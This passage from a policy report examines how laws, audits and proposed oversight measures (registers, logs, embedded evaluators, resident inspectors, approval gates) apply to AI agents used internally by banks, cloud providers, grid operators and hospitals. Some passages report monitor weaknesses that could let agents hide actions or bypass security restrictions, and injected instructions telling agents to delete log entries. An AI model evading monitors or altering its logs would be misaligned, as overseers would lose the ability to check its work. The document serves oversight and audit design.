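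Some developers can claim that a system with an Annex III purpose is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. They still have to register the system and name the exemption, but since the amendment they no longer have to publish a short explanation of why the exemption applies. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but the public cannot check the developer's claim.

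### American laws for developers of advanced models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use directly, but their main duties apply only to large developers of frontier models. These are companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 calculations. A cloud company that trains its own models could meet both conditions. A big bank exceeds the revenue threshold, but neither law covers it if it buys its model, however much authority its agents have.

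Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws were nearly identical on internal use after New York amended its act. Both require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review these assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively internally". They must also send the state confidential summaries of the assessments, normally every three months, although California lets them propose another reasonable schedule.

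Suppose a cloud provider's maintenance agent runs on one of these models. The provider would have to assess whether its internal use of the model could cause a catastrophe, but it would not have to tell the state that the agent had restarted the wrong server 40 times. A bank that rents those servers would not receive the summary.

The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would give the government deeper access by requiring developers of the most advanced systems to hand over code, training data and the models themselves on request. The bill would ban developers from deploying a system that does not comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill provides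 no way to enforce its demands in that case. A bank that buys its model would again fall outside the bill.

### Three gaps, and what has changed since January

The three gaps Kwon and Casper identify (unclear scope, assessments at fixed moments and missing information) take a different form in each law. The table shows the laws as they stood in January 2026.

| Law | Unclear scope | Assessment of changing systems | Missing information |
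|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Own use seems to count, but its limits are untested | The developer judges whether a change to its model is important enough to reassess | For a model that it uses only internally, the developer mainly provides a general description of its safety process |
| SB 53 | No definition of "extensive" internal use | Regular summaries; the developer decides which changes matter in between | No register of developers; the state receives summaries without the test data |
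| RAISE Act | No definition of "extensive" internal use; limited to models with a link to New York | Regular summaries; the developer decides which changes matter in between | Developers must register, but do not have to list their internal systems |
| AIREA (proposed) | The ban on deployment covers only outside access | The bill treats deployment as a single event | The government can demand almost anything, but must first know whom to ask |

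A regulator may need to know how powerful an internal model is before it can show that the law applies, but it cannot demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. New York's register helps by identifying the developers. California also protects certain employees who report dangers, so an insider could alert the state.

The European entry probably understates what the Act requires. Kwon and Casper write that detailed reports are due only when a developer places a model on the market. But they also cite an explanatory passage in the Act that treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On that reading, internal use should trigger the detailed report too. The passage exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent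 that maintains servers for paying customers would probably not meet the first condition. The exemption never covers the most powerful models.

Europe has also strengthened enforcement since January. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The July amendment also put its AI Office in charge of most AI systems built on a model from the same developer, which would include a cloud provider's maintenance agent built on its own model. The Office can inspect premises in the EU and order a company to explain a system, give access to it and keep records. A company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The Office must publish its decisions against companies and name them, while bank supervisors usually disclose much less.

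These powers reduce the circular problem, because the AI Office can request information on its own initiative before it opens an investigation. But it still has to know enough to ask, and a maintenance agent that is not high-risk is subject to few duties that the Office can enforce. Financial supervisors remain responsible for high-risk systems that banks build for their financial services, and national authorities remain responsible for infrastructure safety components. If a bank buys a finished loan agent from the company that made the agent's underlying model, the AI Office oversees the seller and a national authority oversees the bank, so each may see only part of what went wrong.

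### Electricity: rules that follow the service

A grid operator has the same duties whether it buys an agent or builds its own. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. Like the OCC, NERC looks at what a system can affect rather than how advanced it is. Its cyber security standards cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can open a circuit breaker would meet this test, while one that only drafts maintenance reports would not.

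For their more important control systems, operators must restrict access, log security events, and authorise and document software changes. This partly closes Kwon and Casper's second gap, because the operator has to deal with each change when it happens. An operator would find it hard to meet the requirement with a rented model that its developer updates every week without asking. The standards also expect operators to show that they control particular equipment, which has long made it difficult to run important grid controls on a public cloud. An operator connecting a rented model directly to its control room would face the same difficulty.

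Other rules assume that people do the work. People with access to important control systems need training and a background check, and those who run the grid in real time need a NERC certificate. An AI agent cannot hold that certificate, and the standards contain no equivalent test for agents.

The public learns very little about compliance. Since 2020, NERC and FERC have kept the details of cyber security violations confidential, including the operators' names, because attackers could use them. NERC's cyber security standards also leave out most local distribution networks, so they may not cover an agent that cuts off power to one town.

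Like the American grid standards, the EU's NIS2 directive covers an agent because of the service that depends on it. The directive requires organisations in electricity, health care and cloud computing to manage the risks to the systems they use, including risks from suppliers, and authorities can inspect these organisations.

Neither set of rules explains how to control an agent. The guidance from the six Five Eyes cyber security agencies partly fills this gap. It is useful to developers and also to buyers, including the banks and grid operators that SB 53 does not cover. A grid operator that followed its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would keep them away from circuit breakers. But the guidance is voluntary, and an operator that ignores it does not have to tell anyone. After a failure, a regulator or court might use it to judge whether the operator had been careful.

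### What four organisations owe

The US health privacy law HIPAA is an example of a sector rule that covers an AI agent's access to data but not the quality of its decisions. Hospitals must record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, so there should be a record when an agent opens a patient's file. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the government publishes the hospital's name. HIPAA does not require a report when an agent ranks a patient too low in the queue without exposing any data.

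The table compares the main duties that four organisations each have for one internal agent. It assumes that the bank, the grid operator and the hospital buy their models. The EU's duties for high-risk AI start in December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III, and agents already in service by then may be exempt.

| Organisation and agent | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Binding rules for the sector |
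|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: investigates disputes and releases payments | Probably not high-risk; support staff knowledge of AI | None | DORA in the EU; US rules on electronic transfers and general banking law |
| Cloud provider that builds models: repairs servers | Usually not high-risk; separate duties for its model | If it is a large frontier developer, assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries | NIS2; direct oversight by financial authorities if they have designated it |
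| Grid operator: can switch power lines on and off | Probably high-risk; human oversight, monitoring and logs; the developer registers it nationally | None | NERC standards in the US; NIS2 in the EU |
| Hospital: ranks emergency patients | High-risk; human oversight, monitoring and logs; a public hospital also registers its use | None | HIPAA in the US; NIS2 and medical device law in the EU |

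## What an independent auditor can establish

Banks and utilities mostly check their own agents. An independent auditor can test their claims, because the organisation shows the auditor records that it would never show a customer. But an organisation can call itself "audited" after an examination of its accounts, its controls or an agent's behaviour, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the other two.

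### Three kinds of assurance

| | Audit of accounts | Attestation of controls, such as SOC 2 | Test of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the opinion covers | Whether the accounts are free of material error | Whether the controls that the company describes exist and work | What the agent does in the tester's cases |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The company that uses the agent, or its vendor |
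| Who may read it | Anyone, if the company is listed | Mainly customers, usually under confidentiality terms | Whoever commissioned it, unless they share it |
| Does it address agents? | Only if an agent could cause a material error | Only if the described system includes them | Yes, in the version and set-up tested |

An error in the accounts is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on them. Auditors often start by setting the threshold at about 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $20 million if the invented bank earns $400 million before tax. Two hundred wrong releases of $400 each would total $80,000, or 0.4% of that threshold, so the auditor could miss all of them and still give a correct opinion on the accounts.

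SOC 2 is a reporting format from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) that cloud providers often use to reassure customers. A company describes its system and controls, and an accountant gives an opinion on both. A Type 1 report covers a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The controls on access and software changes apply to a maintenance agent's account as well as an engineer's. A clean report might therefore show that a manager approved the agent's permissions, but not what the agent did with them.

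Accountants often test an automated control only once or a few times, because ordinary software treats the same input the same way every time. That is enough for the $500 limit in the bank's payment software, but not for the agent's judgement about whether a customer authorised a payment, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

In a behaviour test, the tester tries to make an agent use forbidden tools, open restricted data and take decisions outside its task. AIUC, which promotes its own standard for agents, gives the example of an agent that might make an unauthorised refund. The test report records the pass mark, the failures, the repairs and the results of a second test. The firm that uses the agent, not the tester, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

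AIUC also argues that a supplier's certificate or a test of the model alone cannot show that a bank has configured its agent safely. This argument helps AIUC's business, but it is right, because the model's developer cannot test a $500 limit that exists only in the bank's own software.

### An audit of the payment-dispute agent

Suppose the invented bank's board hires an auditor to examine the payment agent, with access to the bank's records and staff.

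The auditor starts by comparing two lists from different teams. The agent inventory contains 43 agents, while the software that checks credentials lists 46 programs that have called a language model in the past 90 days. Three programs are therefore missing from the inventory. They may be harmless trials, but nobody has assessed them. An agent that uses an employee's login would not stand out on either list, so the auditor also looks for staff accounts that are active all night or send requests faster than anyone could type.

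Next, the auditor compares the agent's inventory entry with the live settings. The auditor also checks the history of those settings, because an employee could raise the limit for an hour and then restore it. Stephen T, the fraud specialist who replied to the FSB, wants changes to a limit to be as easy to detect as breaches of it. He also says a limit is useless if the agent can avoid it by using another payment channel. The auditor should therefore attempt a $501 release through every channel the agent can reach.

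The auditor then compares the action log with the payment system's records and draws a random sample of actions. For each sampled action, the auditor reads the whole dispute up to that point, because an action can look harmless by itself but complete a forbidden sequence, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

Some disputes are worth rerunning on a copy of the agent that cannot move money. If the agent gets a particular dispute wrong one time in 20, a single rerun has a 5% chance of showing the error, and 20 reruns have a 64% chance of showing it at least once. The auditor can also change one detail at a time, for example by hiding an instruction in a document. These tests require the model version that handled the original case, which the bank may no longer be able to get.

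Finally, the auditor orders a shutdown without warning the team that runs the agent, at an hour when a delay would do little harm. The agent usually takes about 14 actions a minute, so it could take about 140 more during a ten-minute shutdown. The auditor then tries each of the agent's old credentials, because a shutdown has to cancel those too.

### Why the log needs a second record

An action log is weak evidence if the agent or the people who run it could have changed it. An attacker might have told the agent to delete entries, or the team that runs it might have altered the log to make the agent's error rate look low. A fault could also lose entries, which is probably more common than tampering. An auditor who reads only the log cannot detect any of this, because missing entries cannot appear in the sample.

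The payment system keeps its own record of every movement of money, which the bank needs to balance its books. Suppose that record shows 2,040 payments released under the agent's credential on one day, but the log contains only 2,000. The bank then has to explain the other 40, which an auditor could not have found by sampling the log, however large the sample.

The auditor has to check that every payment has a release in the log and that every release has a payment. A release with no matching payment could be a request that failed, or an entry that someone added later. Equal totals are not enough, since one missing entry and one invented entry cancel out, so the auditor has to match each release to a payment by amount, recipient and time.

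The two records also have to be independent, because a match between them proves little if the same administrators can edit both. Stephen T recommends records that reveal tampering, share a synchronised clock and can be verified by someone other than the agent's vendor. He also wants the parties to a transaction to be able to reconcile their records. The recipient's bank could then confirm a release even if the invented bank had altered both of its own records.

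Reconciling the agent's log with a second record works best for payments. If the agent reads a customer's file for no reason, the payment system won't record it, so the auditor needs the database's access records. For some facts, such as what an employee saw on the approval screen, there may be no second record.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen actions and finds no violations. If the true share of violations is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper bound on the true share is about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same bound.

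At 20,000 actions a day, a violation rate of 0.1% is 20 violations a day, or 7,300 a year. The true number could be zero, but the sample does not rule out 20 a day. The table shows how the bound changes with sample size, assuming an auditor needs four minutes per action.

| Actions checked | Violations found | 95% upper bound | Violations a day at that rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 1,900 | 2 hours |
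| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 20 | 200 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 32 | 200 hours |
| 60,000 | 0 | 0.005% | 1 | 4,000 hours |

The calculation holds only if every action, including any missing from the log, has the same chance of selection. The auditor must pick actions separately, because errors often come in runs and a few consecutive hours of work might fall between them. The auditor must also recognise every violation. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the best screen still approved 24% of unsafe requests. An auditor who missed violations at that rate could rule out only rates above about 26 violations a day.

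A random sample also gives every action equal weight, although opening a record is much less dangerous than releasing money. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 daily actions are releases. A sample of 3,000 actions would include only about 300 releases, so even if the auditor found no violations, all 20 of the possible daily violations could be wrong releases. If the auditor instead drew all 3,000 from the releases, a clean result would limit wrong releases to about two a day. The auditor would learn nothing about the other 18,000 daily actions, but that may be a reasonable trade-off.

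A random sample of an agent's actions is unlikely to catch rare disasters. If seven of the agent's 7.3 million actions in a year were catastrophic, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. The auditor has to look for such actions deliberately, by attacking the agent and by examining every unusually large payment. Software can also check every released payment against a simple rule, such as requiring approval above $500. Sampling is necessary only when someone has to judge whether the agent's decision was right.

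The result also applies only on average over the period that the auditor sampled. If the auditor spread 3,000 checks evenly over a year, about 250 would fall in any one month. A bad model update in October could cause up to 240 violations a day that month without any appearing in the sample. The sample also provides no direct evidence about a version released after the period ends. To deal with this, the auditor could repeat a fixed set of test cases after each important change and sample more heavily just after it.

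### Who has to hire an auditor

A bank or utility that only deploys agents can normally decide whether to have them audited. CIO Dive says enterprises "may seek out" independent testing of AI. The nearest thing to a compulsory test is in DORA, which requires certain large financial firms in the EU to let specialists attack their live systems at least every three years. Those tests could include an agent, but they are designed to find ways an intruder could get in, not ordinary mistakes.

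AIUC's reply to the FSB proposes that financial firms consider an outside assessment when they lack skills, independence or evidence in-house. It proposes the same when an agent has substantial autonomy or authority, when an agent affects critical operations, customers or markets, when many firms depend on the same supplier, and when a law, a supervisor or a business partner calls for an assessment. The payment agent would qualify on several of these grounds. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and says that firms should be free to use any suitable method. Its list would still cover most agents that matter, so a bank might reasonably seek advice from someone else on how often it needs to pay for an assessment.

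The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. In July the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the United States that requires an outside audit. Its thresholds match those in the California and New York laws, so like them it does not cover a bank that rents its model.

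The Illinois audit would reveal little about ordinary failures, even at a cloud provider that trains its own models. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include managing catastrophic risks from internal use. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so the public would at least see the auditor's view of the developer's internal controls.

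California instead requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state from 2029, under a law enacted on 9 September (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An audit is covered if it assesses controls on an AI system that are necessary for compliance with state law. An audit of whether the payment agent follows Regulation E, which is federal, would probably not count. The law does not require any organisation to be audited. According to the California State Senate, a companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme for independent organisations to assess AI systems and models. A bank could presumably use it.

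*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord of 29 September 2026 as a voluntary agreement between the president and six AI companies. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the companies promise to work with an independent "auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether their controls, monitoring and detection systems work. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, so one company could keep the promise by commissioning a study of its paperwork and another by commissioning a hard test of its models.

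| Arrangement | Whose AI gets an audit | Does it cover a bank or utility that only deploys agents? |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's proposal to the FSB | Financial firms with important or high-risk AI, if they choose | A bank, if the FSB adopts it; not a utility |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody's; it regulates auditors from 2029 | Only if it commissions an audit of controls that state law requires |
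| California SB 813 | Those who volunteer | Possibly, by choice |
| White House accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | No |

### Independence, access and the shortage of auditors

Under all these arrangements, the organisation normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. SB 315 forbids payment that depends on the result and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Those rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

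California's more detailed rules bar auditors from assessing systems or controls they helped to design. A firm also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, worked at the audited company and had an important role in the subject of the audit. The final law bars auditors from taking a job at the company during the audit but not afterwards, so an auditor can start negotiating for one the day after signing the report. An earlier draft would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

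AIUC's certificates raise a different conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and accredits the outside auditors who assess the controls. It may know more about agents than any accountant, but it would lose business if its standard became known as hard to meet, so a reader should look at the test results as well as the certificate.

Even an honest auditor can find only what its access allows. SB 315 entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. These limits protect secrets but make it harder to compare records or return to a doubtful case later. A bank that rents its model can open its own records to the auditor, but it needs contractual audit rights to open its suppliers' records.

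AB 1405 deals sensibly with missing access by requiring the auditor to list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence. The bank's board would learn what remains unchecked from a sentence such as "we could not inspect the cloud provider's maintenance log". However, the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited organisation, so customers would see that sentence only if the bank chose to share it.

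There may also be too few qualified auditors. An audit of the payment agent requires someone who can trace a payment through a bank's books and someone who can manipulate a language model, and few firms have long experience of both. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date gave the field only about a year and a half to build the expertise that Illinois requires. SB 315 helps a little by accepting auditing firms that hire or contract with specialists in frontier model safety. If banks and utilities also needed audits, they would compete with the developers for these specialists.

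Strict independence rules make the shortage of qualified auditors worse. If only five firms understood payment agents and three of them had helped a bank design its controls, only two could audit that bank. Excluding the other three is still better than letting a firm check its own work, but it may mean higher prices and a long wait.

Sharing audits would let the available experts cover more firms. The FSB's draft practices discuss pooled audits, in which several firms rely on one examination of a common supplier. AIUC warns, however, that depending on a few assurance providers or test methods can cause false confidence. If one auditor examined a cloud provider for 100 banks and overlooked a fault in its maintenance agent, all 100 banks would be relying on the same flawed audit.

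## Proposals for more outside oversight

An audit covers a period that has already ended, and a bank or utility can normally choose not to have one. Researchers, regulators and AI companies have proposed ways to give outsiders information sooner or more regularly. Many concern AI developers, so banks, cloud providers and utilities would have to adapt them.

### Registers of high-consequence agents

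A confidential register would show a supervisor which of a firm's agents could do serious harm. The firm would file an entry before such an agent starts work and update it whenever the agent's authority changes. The invented bank's entry might record that the payment agent runs on a bought model, that the head of disputes is responsible for it, and that it can release up to $500 by itself.

Stephen T, the fraud specialist who replied to the FSB's consultation, wants a bank's own inventory to show whether each agent can move money, make commitments on the bank's behalf or change customer data, and how far it can delegate work to other agents. A confidential register could draw on this inventory, but would also require the bank to send part of it to the supervisor.

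Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Law at the Speed of AI*, proposing an independent legal registry that ties every agent to an identified person or organisation. Agents would have to be registered to take part in the economy. They argue that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. This matters less for the payment agent, since the bank is accountable for it anyway, than for agents from several companies that deal with each other. Blycha and colleagues list testing in practice among their open questions.

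Similar registers already exist. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which listed more than 1,700 in 2024, many of them internal. Under DORA, financial firms in the EU give their supervisors a register of their technology contracts, and the authorities used those registers to choose the first 19 critical providers. But agents are easier to overlook than contracts, which a firm can find by looking at what it pays for. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations have agents in use that nobody approved, although they cite no survey. A supervisor could check for missing entries as an auditor would, by comparing the register with the software that issues credentials.

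A register of every agent that can move money would also help a thief. It could leave out which server each agent runs on and how the agent logs in, because the supervisor does not need those details.

### Regular summaries of internal use

Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies tell selected government agencies about a new system's capabilities, test results and safety measures before using it internally. Large developers already send California and New York regular summaries of catastrophic risks, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither state has an independent way to verify these summaries.

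A bank could report how many agents can move money, how many payments they released, how many requests employees refused and how many payments the bank later reversed. For most banks, these totals would be a better subject than catastrophic risk. If 100 banks reported them, a supervisor could notice an increase in errors that looked like bad luck at each bank. Quarterly figures would show the increase late, so a supervisor might want the number of reversed payments every week.

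If the bank has 43 agents and each summary takes staff two hours, a quarterly report takes 86 hours. Limiting the report to, say, the five agents that can move money would cut this to ten hours. Stix and colleagues suggest giving companies something in return for information, such as access to energy or government help with security. Access to energy might persuade a developer that is short of electricity for its data centres, but a bank would probably care more about not having to answer the same questions from three supervisors.

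### Agent identifiers and logs

The proposal for agent identifiers and logs goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which considers three measures: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. The paper covers agents in general, including those the public uses. *IDs for AI Systems*, which Chan wrote with other colleagues the same year, develops the first measure into an identifier for each running copy of a system.

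Suppose the invented bank's payment software attached the agent's identifier to every transfer the agent released. The recipient's bank would immediately know that an agent, not a clerk, had released the money. An investigator could also use the identifier to find the agent's owner, its model version and the relevant part of its log. The invented bank would not have to give the customer or the recipient's bank access to the log.

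Later work has focused on payments. Stephen T says that Google, Mastercard and Visa have announced systems in which signed digital records show what a customer authorised a shopping agent to buy. These systems could be adapted to internal agents, but he warns that a signed authorisation is only part of the evidence, because it does not show what the agent then did. He also wants banks to recheck an agent's credentials at or near the moment it acts, in case someone has stolen them since the last check.

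Authorities could collect the logs in a central store, or leave them with each firm and demand access when needed. A central store would let them search across firms, but if 1,000 banks had an agent like the payment agent, the store would receive 20 million records a day, many of them about named customers. It would also be a very attractive target for attackers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

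Leaving the logs with the firms avoids most of this danger but gives them the chance to alter entries. To guard against that, a bank could send its supervisor a short code each night, calculated from the day's log. If anyone later changed an entry, the log would no longer produce the same code. The supervisor would hold no customer data. The code could not show whether the log was complete to begin with, so an auditor would still have to compare the log with the payment records.

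### Shared incident databases

Organisations that share an incident database report failures and near misses to each other, usually without names. The best-known model comes from aviation in the United States, where pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, since 1976. NASA removes identifying details and publishes what others can learn from. People have a reason to report because they can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly.

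Many large banks already pool data on their operational losses through an industry association called ORX. To cover agents, its members would need to add a few facts, most importantly the model version and the agent's level of authority. If the invented bank's agent started making errors after a model update, reports of similar errors from three other banks using the same version would suggest that the update was the cause.

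Stephen T makes a similar argument about fraud. A criminal can spread activity across many banks so that it looks low-risk at each one. He adds that if the banks' software then froze accounts or cut connections everywhere at once, some firms could run short of cash. To help with either problem, banks would have to share warnings within hours, much faster than they share data on past losses.

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on press reports, so they contain few internal failures. A confidential database might collect more, but it would still depend on firms to report their own failures. A bank with few entries might have reliable agents, or it might not be reporting their failures.

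### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but are based inside a company, with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to this arrangement and called on its competitors to do the same. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment. The evaluators would report incidents, examine how a company trains its models and check whether it follows its own safety practices.

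OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August, when one researcher each from the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined the system that monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and use all of their users' permissions. OpenAI told the researchers it had repaired every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

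Those results are also useful outside AI companies. Banks too rely on software to monitor their agents, and two outsiders found serious gaps in such software within three weeks at a company with far more AI expertise than most banks.

Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools in October. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers.

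| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in 2026 | July | October | November |
| People and length | Two people, three weeks | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months |
| Subject | Monitoring of internal agents | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models undermine their own controls, including during internal use |
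| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Much like a colleague, except on restricted subjects | Freely with approved employees; others only after telling OpenAI |
| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | No prior approval; redactions only in categories set in advance | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits on the work |

Redaction rules matter a great deal. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed from the public summary. At Anthropic, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Readers can then learn that something is missing and whether the evaluators object. Anthropic does not give every evaluator these rights. SecureBio,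 which works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's website. It had reviewed several of the company's risk reports before getting employee-like access, so the October and November reviews may not show what the new access adds.

### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

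Critics think OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators have very narrow tasks and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. She says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. This also applies to evaluating agents, because a reviewer who has 30 seconds to check each payment knows things that aren't in the logs.

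According to NPR, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Depending on the evaluation, they may also receive source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

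Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the Anthropic arrangement altogether. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that such ties would probably disqualify an accountant, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

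Anthropic has partly addressed the first point by requiring that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six evaluators work separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, though none of this prevents friendships. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs supports the point about numbers. Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell says large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He still prefers the arrangement to having no such arrangement.

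The lack of authority is harder to fix, because a voluntary programme lasts only as long as the company wants it. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but METR has no power to require changes, so its influence comes mainly from publication.

Anthropic withholds customer data from METR, but a bank would need different terms, because the payment agent's log consists largely of customer data and nobody could judge a disputed payment without it. The evaluators would therefore need duties of confidentiality like those of examiners. In Britain, financial regulators can already require a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert, and can appoint the expert themselves. An evaluator appointed this way could examine the bank's agents, and the bank could not end the work if it disliked the findings. At a cloud provider, one team could examine the maintenance agent on behalf of all the banks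 that depend on it.

### Resident inspectors on the nuclear model

Kwon and Casper contrast AI companies with US nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced resident inspectors in the late 1970s and has traditionally assigned at least two to each site. The inspectors walk through the plant, attend meetings, read maintenance records and report to the NRC. The NRC can order changes and publishes most findings that do not concern security.

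An agent that restarts servers within seconds would act too fast for an inspector at a cloud provider to watch, but she could read the action log the same afternoon, ask engineers why they had stopped the agent, and see minor mistakes that the provider does not have to report. At the invented bank, she could stand beside the people who approve payments and time how long they take.

On-site inspectors would cost too much for most firms. Two at each of roughly 4,000 US banks would mean about 8,000 people, and few experts understand both banking and AI agents. Inspectors would make more sense at a handful of cloud providers and at the largest banks, where the OCC already has examiners all year. Those examiners could look at agents without a new law, although recent limits on formal findings would restrict what they could make a bank correct.

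Inspectors who spend years at one company may also start to see problems the way its staff do. The NRC addresses this mainly by limiting how long an inspector can stay at a plant, normally to seven years. A shorter limit would give more protection but waste some of the knowledge that makes a resident inspector useful.

### Protected reporting by staff

The public first heard about Amazon's December 2025 failure because employees talked to a newspaper. A protected reporting channel would let employees tell an authority instead, without risking their jobs. They could report problems whenever they noticed them, including things the company had chosen not to write down.

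Kwon and Casper found that New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent to California's whistleblower protection for certain employees of large AI developers. Federal law separately protects US bank employees who tell a banking regulator about a possible violation of law or gross mismanagement. This would cover someone at the invented bank who reported that the agent closed disputes without a proper investigation. It is less certain to cover a complaint that reviewers have only 30 seconds per payment, because a poor control may be neither illegal nor gross mismanagement. It would not cover an engineer at the bank's cloud provider.

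To help with oversight of agents, the law would have to cover suppliers' staff, and it would have to cover reports of serious weaknesses in controls as well as violations. It would also need an authority with people who can tell a real warning from a grievance. Even then, employees can report only what they see, and they may not see what an agent does when it works unsupervised at night.

### Approval gates between stages of autonomy

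In June 2024, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, proposed gates between the stages of banks' AI use. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he compared AI with electronic trading, which first supplied information to human traders, then assisted them and finally traded on their behalf. He said the risks of weak controls rise steeply at each stage, so a bank should have controls and clear accountability in place before it moves to the next one.

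The payment agent could start by recommending outcomes, then release payments that an employee has approved, and finally release payments of up to $500 by itself. Before allowing that last stage, the bank could have employees independently check 3,000 of the agent's recommendations. If they found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.1%, as with an audit sample. The bank could also require a successful shutdown test.

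In Hsu's version, the bank decides when to open the gate, so outsiders are not automatically told. A supervisor could ask for notice and the test results before an agent reaches the final stage. The OCC's framework does not require this. A utility could use the same stages for an agent that first suggests how to reroute electricity and later reroutes it. A cloud provider might let an agent that has passed the last gate automatically restart one server but not a whole region.

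Gates delay useful automation, and a manager who has promised savings will want to get through the gates quickly. They work badly if the supplier later updates the model without telling the bank, because the test results no longer describe the agent. Hsu also argued that the companies that supply AI and those that use it should share responsibility, as with cloud computing. Requiring suppliers to announce updates would fit that idea and let the bank close the gate until it has repeated the tests.

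### Running a critical service without its agents

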